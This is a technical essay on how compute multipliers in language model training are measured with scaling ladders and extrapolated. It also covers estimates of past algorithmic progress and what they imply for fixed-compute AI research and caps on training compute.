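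Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Members of the team also mentioned "a number of very large de-risking runs," according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on an OpenAI discussion of the model.

### How a ladder works

A scaling ladder is a series of models of increasing size trained by one recipe. Testing a change at several sizes, called tiers, shows whether its compute multiplier holds steady, grows or shrinks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a ladder in detail. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The procedure was as follows:

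1. Design models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, all with the same ratio of width to depth.
2. Train every tier on the same number of tokens per active parameter.
3. Fit a scaling law to the baseline's losses, separately for each validation dataset.
4. Make one change, train every tier with it, and calculate the compute multiplier at each.
5. Accept the change if it reliably saves compute across tiers without harming stability or benchmark scores.
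6. From time to time, combine many changes and train the next-largest tier with all of them. If the result agrees with the projection, use the combination as the new baseline.

With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size. The tiers from 300 million to 6 billion parameters therefore span a 400-fold range of compute. A 23.4-billion-parameter model trained at the same ratio would need about 15 times as much compute as the top tier.

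The baseline's scaling law has the form L = a·C^b + c, where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. If a changed model reaches loss L with compute C, its multiplier is

(1/C) · ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

For example, suppose the irreducible loss is 1.90, b is −0.1, and the baseline reaches a loss of 2.700 with 10²⁰ FLOP. A changed model reaches 2.692 with the same compute. Its reducible loss is 1 percent lower, so the baseline would need 0.99^(−10) = 1.11 times as much compute to match it.

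Reflection AI found that a multiplier has to differ from 1 by more than 5 percent to stand out from random variation, which in the example is a loss difference of only about 0.004. It also found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, so the smallest tiers were of limited use.

Differences this small are meaningful only if the test text is new to the model. As a speaker quoted in *GPT 4.5* explains, a change that helps a model memorize will seem to make it smarter if the test text resembles the training text. OpenAI's team tested on the company's internal code because it was not available elsewhere. Reflection AI tested on its own collections of code and web text and removed any overlap from the training data.

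Combining changes in step 6 reveals whether they interfere with one another, which testing them one at a time cannot do. For older changes to the transformer, the combined gain was much smaller than the product of their separate multipliers. Reflection AI also got an early look from the combined runs at how the new recipe affected later training stages, which matters because the ranking of two methods can reverse after fine-tuning, as it did for Muon and AdamW.

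### Making small tiers resemble the final run

A small tier can mislead if it uses data differently from the final run. Beam's training included 8.4 trillion tokens of code drawn from 3.6 trillion unique tokens, so the model saw each token 2.3 times on average. A tier with one hundredth of the training text would use 84 billion tokens of code. If it drew them from the full collection, it would hardly repeat any, and a strict filter would look better than it should.

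Reflection AI solved this with what it calls data-limited subsampling, which shrinks each data source in proportion to the tier's training length. In the example, the tier would have 36 billion unique tokens of code and would also train on each one 2.3 times on average.

The team used the ladder to decide how much web text to keep. It sorted English web pages into 20 quality levels with equal numbers of tokens and tested keeping different numbers of levels. The best choice rose from the top three levels at the smallest scale tested to the top six at the largest scales. Because the final run was much longer than any of these tests, the team kept the top nine. It chose that number by following the direction of the trend, not by making a precise forecast, which was sensible given how few data points it had.

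Small and large models can respond differently to repeated data even when the number of repetitions is matched. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared different numbers of repetitions of text derived from Wikipedia. Models with 35 million parameters had a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24, but models with 80 million had a loss 0.139 lower with 24 than with 36. A data mixture that repeats its best sources many times could look better on small tiers than it would in the final run, even with subsampling. But these models are far smaller than the tiers Reflection AI found informative, and the reversal may be weaker in larger ones.

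Each tier also needs suitable hyperparameters. Reflection AI used fitted laws, one of the approaches to hyperparameter transfer described earlier, for the peak learning rate η and the peak weight decay per step λ:

η = C₁ · N^(−α₁) · D^(−0.32) · B^0.5

λ = C₂ · N^(−α₂) · D^(−0.64) · B

N is the number of active parameters outside the vocabulary table, D is the number of training tokens, and B is the batch size. With ten times as many tokens, the learning rate falls by a factor of 2.1 and the weight decay by a factor of 4.4. The team took the exponents for D and B in the learning rate law from earlier research and doubled them for the weight decay law, so it had to fit only the four remaining constants to searches on the lower tiers.

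This saves a lot of tuning, but the borrowed exponents may not suit every change. A change that needs different settings can look worse than it is, as happened when Chen and colleagues trained their boundary operator with a standard transformer's settings.

### The uncertainty of a projection

Suppose a developer tests a change at three tiers and measures multipliers of 1.20 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.15 at 10²⁰ and 1.10 at 10²¹, each with a standard error of 5 percent. The developer wants to know whether the change will help in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

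A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the multiplier falls by about 4 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it gives a multiplier of 0.92, which would make the change slightly harmful. The standard error of the projected logarithm is

σ · √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

Here σ is the error of one measurement, n the number of tiers, x the base-10 logarithm of the target compute, x̄ the average base-10 logarithm of the tiers' compute, and S the sum of the tiers' squared distances from x̄. The target is five orders of magnitude from the middle of the ladder, so the error is 0.05 × √(1/3 + 25/2) = 0.18. The 95 percent range for the multiplier is therefore 0.65 to 1.31.

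The downward slope in the fit is only about 1.2 standard errors from zero, so a constant gain would also fit the three measurements well. If the developer assumes a constant gain, the estimate at 10²⁵ FLOP is 1.15, with a range of 1.09 to 1.22. The decision to accept or reject the change therefore depends on whether the developer assumes a constant or a shrinking gain, and the measurements are too imprecise to test that assumption.

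More runs or larger tiers would narrow the range:

| Runs with the changed method | Compute for these runs (FLOP) | 95% range at 10²⁵ FLOP: estimate multiplied or divided by |
|---|---|---|
| One at each of 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.42 |
| Three at each of 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 1.23 |
| One at each tier from 10¹⁹ to 10²² | 1.1 × 10²² | 1.23 |
| One at each tier from 10¹⁹ to 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.14 |

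Repeating the small runs narrows the range as much as adding a tier at 10²² FLOP and takes less than a third of the compute. But repetition averages out only random errors. It doesn't correct poor tuning or an inaccurate baseline curve, and testing whether the trend bends at larger scale requires a larger tier.

A shorter extrapolation also reduces uncertainty. With three evenly spaced tiers between 500 million and 6 billion active parameters and the same 5 percent error, a projection to 23.4 billion parameters would be uncertain by a factor of only 1.17. This is one advantage of a ladder like Reflection AI's, whose top tier is close to the target.

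### Picking winners from noisy results

Developers test many changes and keep the ones that look best, which overstates the gains from those changes. Suppose a developer tests 20 changes at a single tier, again with a standard error of 5 percent, and none of them has any effect. The best will still appear, on average, to have a multiplier of about 1.10. With 100 useless changes, that figure rises to about 1.13.

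Picking the change with the best measured gain also overstates the benefit when some changes work. If the true effects of the 20 changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 percent, the best measured gain averages about 11.5 percent, while the true gain of that change averages about 3 percent. Selecting changes by their projected multipliers overstates the benefit even more, because projections are noisier. With the three-tier ladder above, the best of 20 useless changes would have a projected multiplier of about 1.4 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

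Requiring a gain at every tier protects well against accepting useless changes. A useless change has about a 16 percent chance of exceeding a 5 percent threshold at one tier, so about three of the 20 would pass. Fewer than one in 200 useless changes would pass at all three tiers if the errors are independent, but they may not be, because every multiplier on a ladder relies on the same baseline curve.

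This protection also screens out real improvements. A change with a real gain of 3 percent would pass at all three tiers only about 4 percent of the time. If the gains from ten such changes multiplied, the total would be a factor of 1.34, so a developer who tests each change separately could miss a substantial improvement. Testing them as a bundle would make the total gain easy to detect but would not show which changes produced it. Missing small gains matters if progress comes from many small steps. *GPT 4.5* quotes a speaker who expects future gains in data efficiency to come from stacking improvements of 10 or 20 percent.

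Developers can also repeat the winning experiment with new random seeds and use only the new results to estimate the gain. Another check is to measure something the change should not affect. When Reflection AI compared ways of selecting English web pages, it also measured the loss on code and scientific text, where it expected little difference. A large apparent gain there would have suggested noise or a mistake.

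### How well small runs predict large ones

Forecasts of a single recipe's loss are often accurate. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from runs with 1,000 times less compute. Reflection AI says Beam also matched its predicted performance. Chen and colleagues' largest grown model came close to its forecast.

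Choosing between two recipes requires more precision than forecasting does. With an exponent of 0.1, an error of 1 percent in the reducible loss changes the estimated compute by about 10 percent, which is small for a forecast but twice the gain Reflection AI tries to detect. As *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* argues, small runs alone cannot establish that their results hold at larger scale. A developer therefore has to check those results with larger runs.

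Benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) built a ladder for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. They predicted a model's loss on each task from its size and the amount of text it was trained on, then predicted its accuracy from that loss. Using about 1 percent of the target models' compute, they predicted the accuracy of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters to within 2 points on four multiple-choice tasks.

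Performance on many tasks scales less predictably. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. On some tasks, performance gets worse as models grow, and sometimes then recovers. On others, models do no better than chance until they have been trained with a lot of compute (*Signal and Noise*, 2025). A small run cannot show whether a change helps on such a task, so developers often compare losses instead. This works best when every model trains on the same data.

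Comparisons of datasets do not meet that condition. DataDecide, a collection of models released by Magnusson and colleagues in 2025, can be used to check how often small runs pick the better of two datasets. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses it to compare 25 datasets. The true ranking is based on the average accuracy of billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 possible pairs of datasets that a small model puts in the right order, so guessing would give 50 percent.

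Magnusson and colleagues found that models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80 percent of dataset pairs correctly, and that none of the scaling-law methods they tried did better with the same compute. This accuracy is useful for discarding poor datasets, though it leaves about 60 pairs in the wrong order. Many of these pairs are probably datasets of similar quality, where choosing the worse one does little harm. But late in development, most remaining candidates are likely to be similar, so small runs become less helpful.

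The learning rate of the small runs also affects how well they predict which datasets are best for large models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared dataset rankings from small and large models, using more than 20,000 training runs. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With much lower learning rates, it was above 0.92 for all three small architectures. If the scores follow a normal distribution, these correlations correspond to about 78 and 88 percent of dataset pairs in the right order. A very low learning rate trains a model poorly, but the developer needs only the ranking from these runs. One likely reason the low rate helps is that the best learning rate varies by dataset, so a standard rate favours some datasets over others.

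Tuning may also explain why researchers disagree about how small a useful model can be. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size produced no reliable law, 64 produced an imprecise one, and 256 produced an accurate one. Such a search is practical because the smallest models train in under an hour on one chip.

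Small models need this effort because good settings are rarer for them. About 8 percent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, a developer would need 37 random tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. Even then, the result would not be precise enough to detect a multiplier of 1.05.

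Reflection AI used one tuning law across its whole ladder, and small errors in that law would hurt the smallest models most. Its experience with models below 500 million parameters therefore doesn't prove that such models are uninformative. But the advice in *Small-Scale Experiments* is meant for changes to the model, and Reflection AI also used its ladder to choose data.

### Stability problems that appear at scale

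Some techniques save little or no compute in small models but prevent large ones from breaking down. A ladder that measured only compute multipliers would not capture this benefit.

Beam needed several such techniques. Like many recent mixture-of-experts models, it selects experts by adding a bias to each expert's score, and the biases are adjusted during training to keep the experts about equally used. At large scale, routing can become unstable late in training. Reflection AI suspected that adjustments of a fixed size were too large once the routing had settled, so it kept the adjustment size constant during warmup and then gradually reduced it to zero. This made routing much more stable.

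A second problem was growth in the residual stream. If each step adds an independent output of the same size, the total after n steps is √n times the size of one output. Beam has 52 layers with two steps each, so its stream would grow about tenfold. In a 10-layer model, the stream would grow only 4.5-fold, and the problem would be easier to miss. Reflection AI divides the total by √n, which keeps its size roughly constant at any depth.

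Developers can sometimes provoke the training problems of large models in small ones. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman et al., 2023) examines two problems that others had seen in large transformers. In the first, the scores that attention uses to compare tokens grow too large. In the second, the model's output scores drift away from the log probabilities they should represent. Both appeared in small models trained with high learning rates, and the remedies used in large models also worked there. One remedy, which Beam also uses, is to normalize the numbers that attention compares.

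This suggests testing small models over a wide range of learning rates instead of only at the best one. A technique that widens the range of learning rates at which training works may be valuable at scale even if it doesn't lower the best loss. But training small models at high learning rates may not reproduce every problem that large models have, so developers still need some large test runs.

### Changes that look bad in small runs

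A developer using a ladder may also discard a change that would have helped at full scale. Suppose a new method's multiplier rises by about 12 percent with each tenfold increase in compute and reaches 1 at 10²² FLOP. The multiplier would be 0.71 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 0.79 at 10²⁰ and 0.89 at 10²¹. A developer who accepts only changes that help at every tier would reject the method, even though its multiplier would be 1.41 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

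Removing the vision encoder from models that accept images may be a real example, because the Tencent study's fitted curves predict an advantage only at budgets more than about six times the largest one used in the fit.

Looking at the slope as well as the multiplier would help. In the invented example, the slope is more than three standard errors above zero, so the developer would have good reason to investigate. The projected multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP would still be uncertain, with a 95 percent range from 0.99 to 2.0. Small models can reveal such trends. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that, as models grow, normalizing the input of each step works better than normalizing the residual stream after it. Researchers had taken years to settle that question. Ferbach and colleagues found that optimizers with similar results in small models could perform very differently in larger ones.

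Some ideas may give no useful trend until a model is capable enough. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training and reinforcement learning from people's judgements of a model's answers would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers could have proposed either idea at that scale, but they would have needed larger models to show that it worked.

If a developer wrongly accepts a change, the next tier will often expose the error. But a wrongly rejected change may never be tested at a larger scale, so the known improvements probably include too few that work only in large runs. Retesting a rejected change in a single run of 10²² FLOP takes as much compute as testing nine other changes on the three-tier ladder.

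## Measuring past progress and forecasting with a multiplier that varies

Estimates of how fast AI training has improved usually assume that each improvement's multiplier stays the same at every scale, although a developer can use a scaling ladder to measure how it changes. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is almost a threefold saving each year. Gundlach and colleagues put the total saving at a factor of 22,000. If much of the saving grows with compute, this figure combines the gains from discovering better methods with the gains from using existing ones in larger runs.

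### One rate for every scale

The estimate rests on 231 language models tested on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of news text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* adds a time trend to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/(N·e^(nt))^α + B/(D·e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are yearly rates of progress. A newer model counts as if it had more parameters (N) and more training text (D) than it does. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at a rate of n + d. In the preferred version of the formula, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months.

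The rates n and d don't depend on the size of the model or its training text, so a year of progress saves the same share of compute in a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP as in one of 10²² FLOP. A February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, shows how this can mislead. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and make no other improvement, but the transformer's multiplier grows tenfold by 2025 because training runs get larger. Under the formula, that growth would appear as progress of about 39 percent per year.

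### Rebuilding the total from individual improvements

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by combining the improvements they could measure or estimate. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they get a total of 3,360:

| Improvement | Multiplier | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer with Kaplan and colleagues' split between model size and data | 352 | 72% |
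| Better split between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts models and other gains treated as constant | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are in logarithms because multipliers combine by multiplication. The first two rows, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88 percent.

Small runs gained much less. At a loss of 5.3, which a current transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the measured improvements over an LSTM give a multiplier of 7.9. Multiplying this by published estimates of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers gives about 76. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20 over a decade. Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance every two years, would give a larger gain of 32 times over the same period.

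The total of 76 includes improvements to data and tokenizers, but the total of 3,360 doesn't, because Gundlach and colleagues considered those estimates too uncertain. Leaving these improvements out lowers the small-scale total from 76 to about 16. If they were instead added to the 2023 total, it would rise from 3,360 to about 16,000, not far below 22,000. But that assumes better data helps large runs as much as small ones, which is doubtful for data filtering.

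The match with the historical estimate shows that two scale-dependent changes could explain most of the measured progress, but not that they did. The 2023 total relies on extending the LSTM's curve far beyond the data, and a modest change in the curve's exponent changes the total several-fold. The total is also indexed by the newer method's compute. Indexed by the LSTM's compute, the same fits give only about 600. A calculation this flexible could match many different historical estimates.

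The yearly rates also need to be compared over the same period. A 3,360-fold saving over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is 2.1-fold per year. The usual comparison is with 2.8-fold per year, the rate at which the compute needed halves every eight months. But at that rate, the saving reaches 22,000-fold in only 9.6 years. Spread over the same eleven years, a 22,000-fold saving is 2.5-fold per year.

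### Selection bias and better data

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a problem that would exist even if every gain were constant. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. If developers with better methods also train on more text, the fitted effect of text includes part of the effect of their methods, so the fit underestimates progress in methods. If they train on less text, because they can compete without it, the fit overestimates that progress.

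Whitfill simulated this with the real dataset sizes and dates but an assumed true rate of 45 percent per year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of the methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much the simulation assumes quality varies between developers.

The real data suggest that *Algorithmic progress in language models* overestimates the rate of progress. It estimates an exponent of about 0.04 for training text, whereas controlled experiments give about 0.37. Since the rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, Whitfill calculates as a first pass that the rate could be about nine times too high. Because growth compounds, dividing the rate by nine would shrink the total multiplier from 22,000 to about 3. That is implausibly low, because Gundlach and colleagues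 measured a multiplier of 7.9 even in tiny models.

Another cause of the difference between the exponents is probably that most versions of the formula leave out the irreducible loss. A power law fitted to the whole loss has a smaller exponent than one fitted only to the reducible part. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that including the irreducible loss hardly changes the halving time. Selection bias is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact rate, but a factor of nine is not a reliable estimate of the error.

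Better data is another possible source of progress. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold compute saving per year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI cites an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge to suggest that much of the gain came from replacing raw web text with filtered and model-written text aimed at particular tasks. It also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that grow with compute cannot explain that improvement, because they depend on larger training runs.

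The data explanation fits benchmark scores better than it fits the eight-month estimate, which is based on the loss on Wikipedia articles. Text chosen to teach mathematics or programming can raise benchmark scores a lot but would do little to lower that loss.

Comparing models at one fixed level of performance avoids some of these problems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2's score on the CORE benchmark. It cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The post suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning methods (5), faster code (2.5) and better data (8). Only the learning methods and data reduce the FLOP needed, and together they would do so by a factor of 40, or about 1.7 per year. The breakdown is a guess, but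 the result is close to the 1.57 per year found in the September 2026 experiment on model recipes and datasets, which held compute fixed.

### Separating new ideas from growth in compute

Let M be the multiplier of the best known method over a fixed baseline. M can rise because researchers find better methods or because developers use more compute with the methods they have:

growth of M = growth from new ideas at fixed compute + s × growth of compute

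The growth rates are yearly changes in natural logarithms. The sensitivity s is the percentage by which M changes when compute rises by 1 percent. In symbols:

d ln M/dt = ∂ ln M/∂t + s · d ln C/dt, where s = ∂ ln M/∂ ln C

For two power laws with the same irreducible loss, s is b/a − 1, where a is the baseline's exponent, b is the newer method's exponent and C is the newer method's compute. Gundlach and colleagues take the compute of notable models to grow 4.1-fold per year. With no new ideas at all, the multiplier would then grow as follows:

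| Baseline | Newer method | s | Yearly growth of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2017-style transformer | 0.33 | 1.59 |
| LSTM | Current transformer | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Dense transformer | Mixture-of-experts model with a constant gain of 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Dense transformer | Mixture-of-experts model, 3.1 percent active, by the Ling team's formula | 0.10 | 1.15 |

Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The multiplier grows by about 63 percent per year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against a dense transformer. The models are the same in both cases, so a high growth rate against an old baseline does not mean that methods are still improving. The lack of growth against the dense transformer also depends on treating the mixture-of-experts gain as constant, as the last row of the table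 shows.

A forecast can go wrong if it combines a multiplier from one baseline with the scaling law of another. Suppose an analyst multiplies the yearly 4.1-fold growth in compute by the 1.73-fold growth of the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM. The result, 7.1, is the factor by which an LSTM's compute would have to grow each year to match the transformer. If the analyst then applies the transformer's exponent of 0.093 to this 7.1-fold growth, the forecast counts the transformer's advantage twice and shows the reducible loss falling by 60 percent over five years. The correct figure is 48 percent, which results from using either the transformer's exponent with the 4.1-fold growth or the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 with the 7.1-fold growth.

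Researchers can rarely estimate the two parts of the formula separately from historical data, because compute and methods advanced over the same years. Ideally, they would compare methods from each year at several levels of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability, could not analyse scale dependence because the models it started from did not cover enough orders of magnitude of training compute.

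### What a quoted multiplier should state

A statement such as "training has become 3,000 times more efficient" is incomplete without a baseline. The figure may be reasonable for large runs if the baseline is an LSTM, but it would be a different claim if the baseline were a dense transformer from 2020.

The statement should also include the range of compute and the part of that range researchers measured, because the transformer's multipliers in the thousands come from curves extended beyond the measurements.

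The multiplier also depends on the choice of metric. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates how fast the compute needed for image classification fell. At an accuracy of 60 percent, it halved every 7.7 months, a reduction of about threefold per year. At 88 percent, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a factor of more than 200,000 per year. Few methods can reach the highest accuracies, so a small improvement there can appear to save an enormous amount of compute. A multiplier based on a benchmark should therefore be reported with the benchmark and the score.

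Finally, the developer should state which method's compute the multiplier refers to, because the choice can change the figure tenfold for the LSTM and the transformer. Giving a target loss or score avoids the ambiguity, because it fixes the compute of both methods. For example, a developer could say that a current transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than a one-layer LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3 on web text. For distilled models, the developer should also say whether the figure includes the teacher's compute.

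### AI-automated research with fixed compute

Several researchers have asked whether AI systems that do AI research could rapidly improve their successors even if computing power stopped growing, which is often called a software intelligence explosion. If most past gains depended on larger training runs, progress with fixed compute might be much slower than the historical record suggests.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear in large runs. They estimated multipliers from published results and then tested some of the methods in two small versions of GPT-2:

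| Improvement | Their classification | Multiplier from published results | Measured, 50 million parameters | Measured, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some earlier ones | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
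| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the model runs | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |

The largest published gains are in the compute-dependent group. In the post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the team, concludes that the most important advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. That would make a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve.

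The experiments give this conclusion little support. They did not include the transformer's advantage over older networks or mixture-of-experts models, which account for the largest gains. The supposedly constant gains shrank in the larger model. Together, layer normalization, rotary encoding and a faster implementation of attention gave a multiplier of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. The results for sparse and multi-query attention are also inconsistent. Both reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should give a multiplier of at least 1.

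Critics also object that the largest advances came from small experiments. Sanderson and colleagues put the compute used to train the original transformers at between 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly ten million times less than a frontier run today. The critics argue that small experiments matter if they can reveal methods that work well at scale, even if those methods help less in the experiments themselves. If a method's multiplier rises with scale, a careful scaling analysis could predict a large gain. For multi-query attention, a researcher could simply calculate how much memory a larger model would save.

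The revised version of *Rethinking LLM Advancement* partly accepts this. It explains that "compute-dependent" describes where an improvement helps most, and that researchers may often discover such improvements in smaller experiments.

Josephson also answers a related objection from Tom Davidson, who studies AI-driven acceleration. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer developers can now afford runs close to the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than independent researchers have. This is a fair point about who can find improvements, but it does not show that finding them requires such large experiments.

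The history of the transformer doesn't settle the question either. Very large gains are easier to notice than ordinary ones, so researchers are more likely to find them in small experiments. A 10 percent improvement that appears only in large runs would be much harder to detect.

### Finding an improvement and benefiting from it

Compute can limit progress even when discovery needs little of it. An AI system might invent an architecture as important as the transformer in experiments of 10¹⁹ FLOP. But if nobody can train a model with more than 10²² FLOP, users get only the gain the method offers up to that scale.

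Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the available methods and T the training compute, with capability given by

capability = min(A, T) · T

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 has no effect until compute also grows. AI researchers could then keep finding better methods without making the models they train more capable.

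Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the past may be a poor guide because developers have expected compute to keep growing, and so have had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, researchers, human or AI, could look for such methods, as academic laboratories with few chips already do. A determined search at fixed compute would then find more than past experience suggests, but nobody has measured how much more.

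Epoch AI argues that training compute is probably a serious bottleneck to a software intelligence explosion. Models of such an explosion usually treat research effort as the main source of better methods, sometimes together with the compute used in experiments. If much of the measured improvement instead came from using a few methods in larger runs, these models overestimate the contribution of research. Progress at fixed compute would require either many gains that are the same at every training scale or new methods that scale very well. Epoch AI's author suspects both are hard to find, since developers would otherwise have found more of them already. But better data and reinforcement learning tasks might offer gains that don't need larger runs.

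The same post gives an argument in the other direction. Earlier analyses assumed that methods improve threefold per year, but the author now thinks the rate is closer to tenfold, which would imply a higher return on research effort. However, this higher rate comes mostly from historical data that don't separate new ideas from growth in compute, so it is weak evidence about what research could achieve at fixed compute. Overall, the author now thinks an explosion is less likely than before but doesn't rule it out.

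Forethought explains why scale dependence could raise or lower a forecast. Based on the first version of the reconstruction, it estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew as it did historically, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even that slower rate comes almost entirely from the one-time switch to transformers, which suggests that progress at fixed compute is slow. But each increase in compute may also make new kinds of improvement available. If so, past progress is weak evidence of how many improvements AI researchers could find at a fixed level of 10³² FLOP, a scale nobody has explored yet.

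Some data support the case for slower progress, while the case for faster progress rests mainly on the possibility that the data may not apply at larger scales. That possibility justifies more uncertainty, but it isn't a strong reason to expect explosive progress.

A calculation by Cunningham and colleagues shows how much the measured rate matters. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without more compute or staff if

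r · e · k > 1

The first factor, r, is the return to research, which is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second, e, is the percentage by which one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, raises research effort. The third, k, is how strongly capability responds to better training efficiency. Training efficiency and research effort are both assumed to grow threefold a year, so r is 1, and k is estimated at about 6.5. The condition is then met if e is above about 15 percent per point. A rough estimate of e since early 2025 is 9 percent, which is probably too high because it relies on engineers' own reports of their productivity.

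The estimate of threefold growth in efficiency assumes the same gain at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a lower rate of 1.5-fold per year for small runs. With that figure, r falls to 0.37 and the threshold for e rises from 15 to about 42 percent, so the uncertainty about scale is large enough to change the answer. The lower rate leaves k unchanged, although k also relies on the assumption that better methods and more compute are interchangeable.

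### Limits on the size of training runs

Some proposals would restrict AI development by capping the compute used in any training run. The cap becomes less effective as methods improve, because a run at the cap produces a more capable model. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold per year, so it also calls for restrictions on AI research.

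Only improvements that work at or below the cap can erode it. If much of the threefold rate reflects larger runs, the erosion should be slower. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, different rates have these consequences:

| Yearly saving at the cap | Today's compute matched by a capped run after five years (FLOP) | Years until a capped run matches 10²⁶ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, as the proposal assumes | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |
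| 1.57, as in the 2026 experiment on recipes and datasets | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
| 1.17, from Gundlach and colleagues' constant gains alone | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 29 |

The last rate comes from spreading the 2.6-fold constant gain over the six years from 2017 to 2023. It is probably too low, because it leaves out better data and many smaller improvements. The rate of 1.57 comes from runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, which may differ from runs at the cap.

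Distillation weakens the case for relying on a cap alone. A developer could use a large model trained before the cap took effect, or somewhere it did not apply, to teach a smaller one. The smaller model's training run could stay under the cap while benefiting from compute the cap was meant to exclude. Better data could also improve models trained under the cap, since strict filtering helps most in runs that don't need to repeat their text. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking can improve a model after pretraining, so a cap that covers only pretraining would miss them.

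A cap might also change what researchers look for, because methods that make the most of the permitted compute would become more valuable. Researchers could still use theory and small experiments to develop methods that work best in large runs, and a developer who later trained a much larger model could use many of them at once. Removing a cap could therefore increase capability by more than the added compute alone would suggest.

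Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress but not stop it. This seems right whatever share of the gains is constant across scales, because even small models now take less compute to train.

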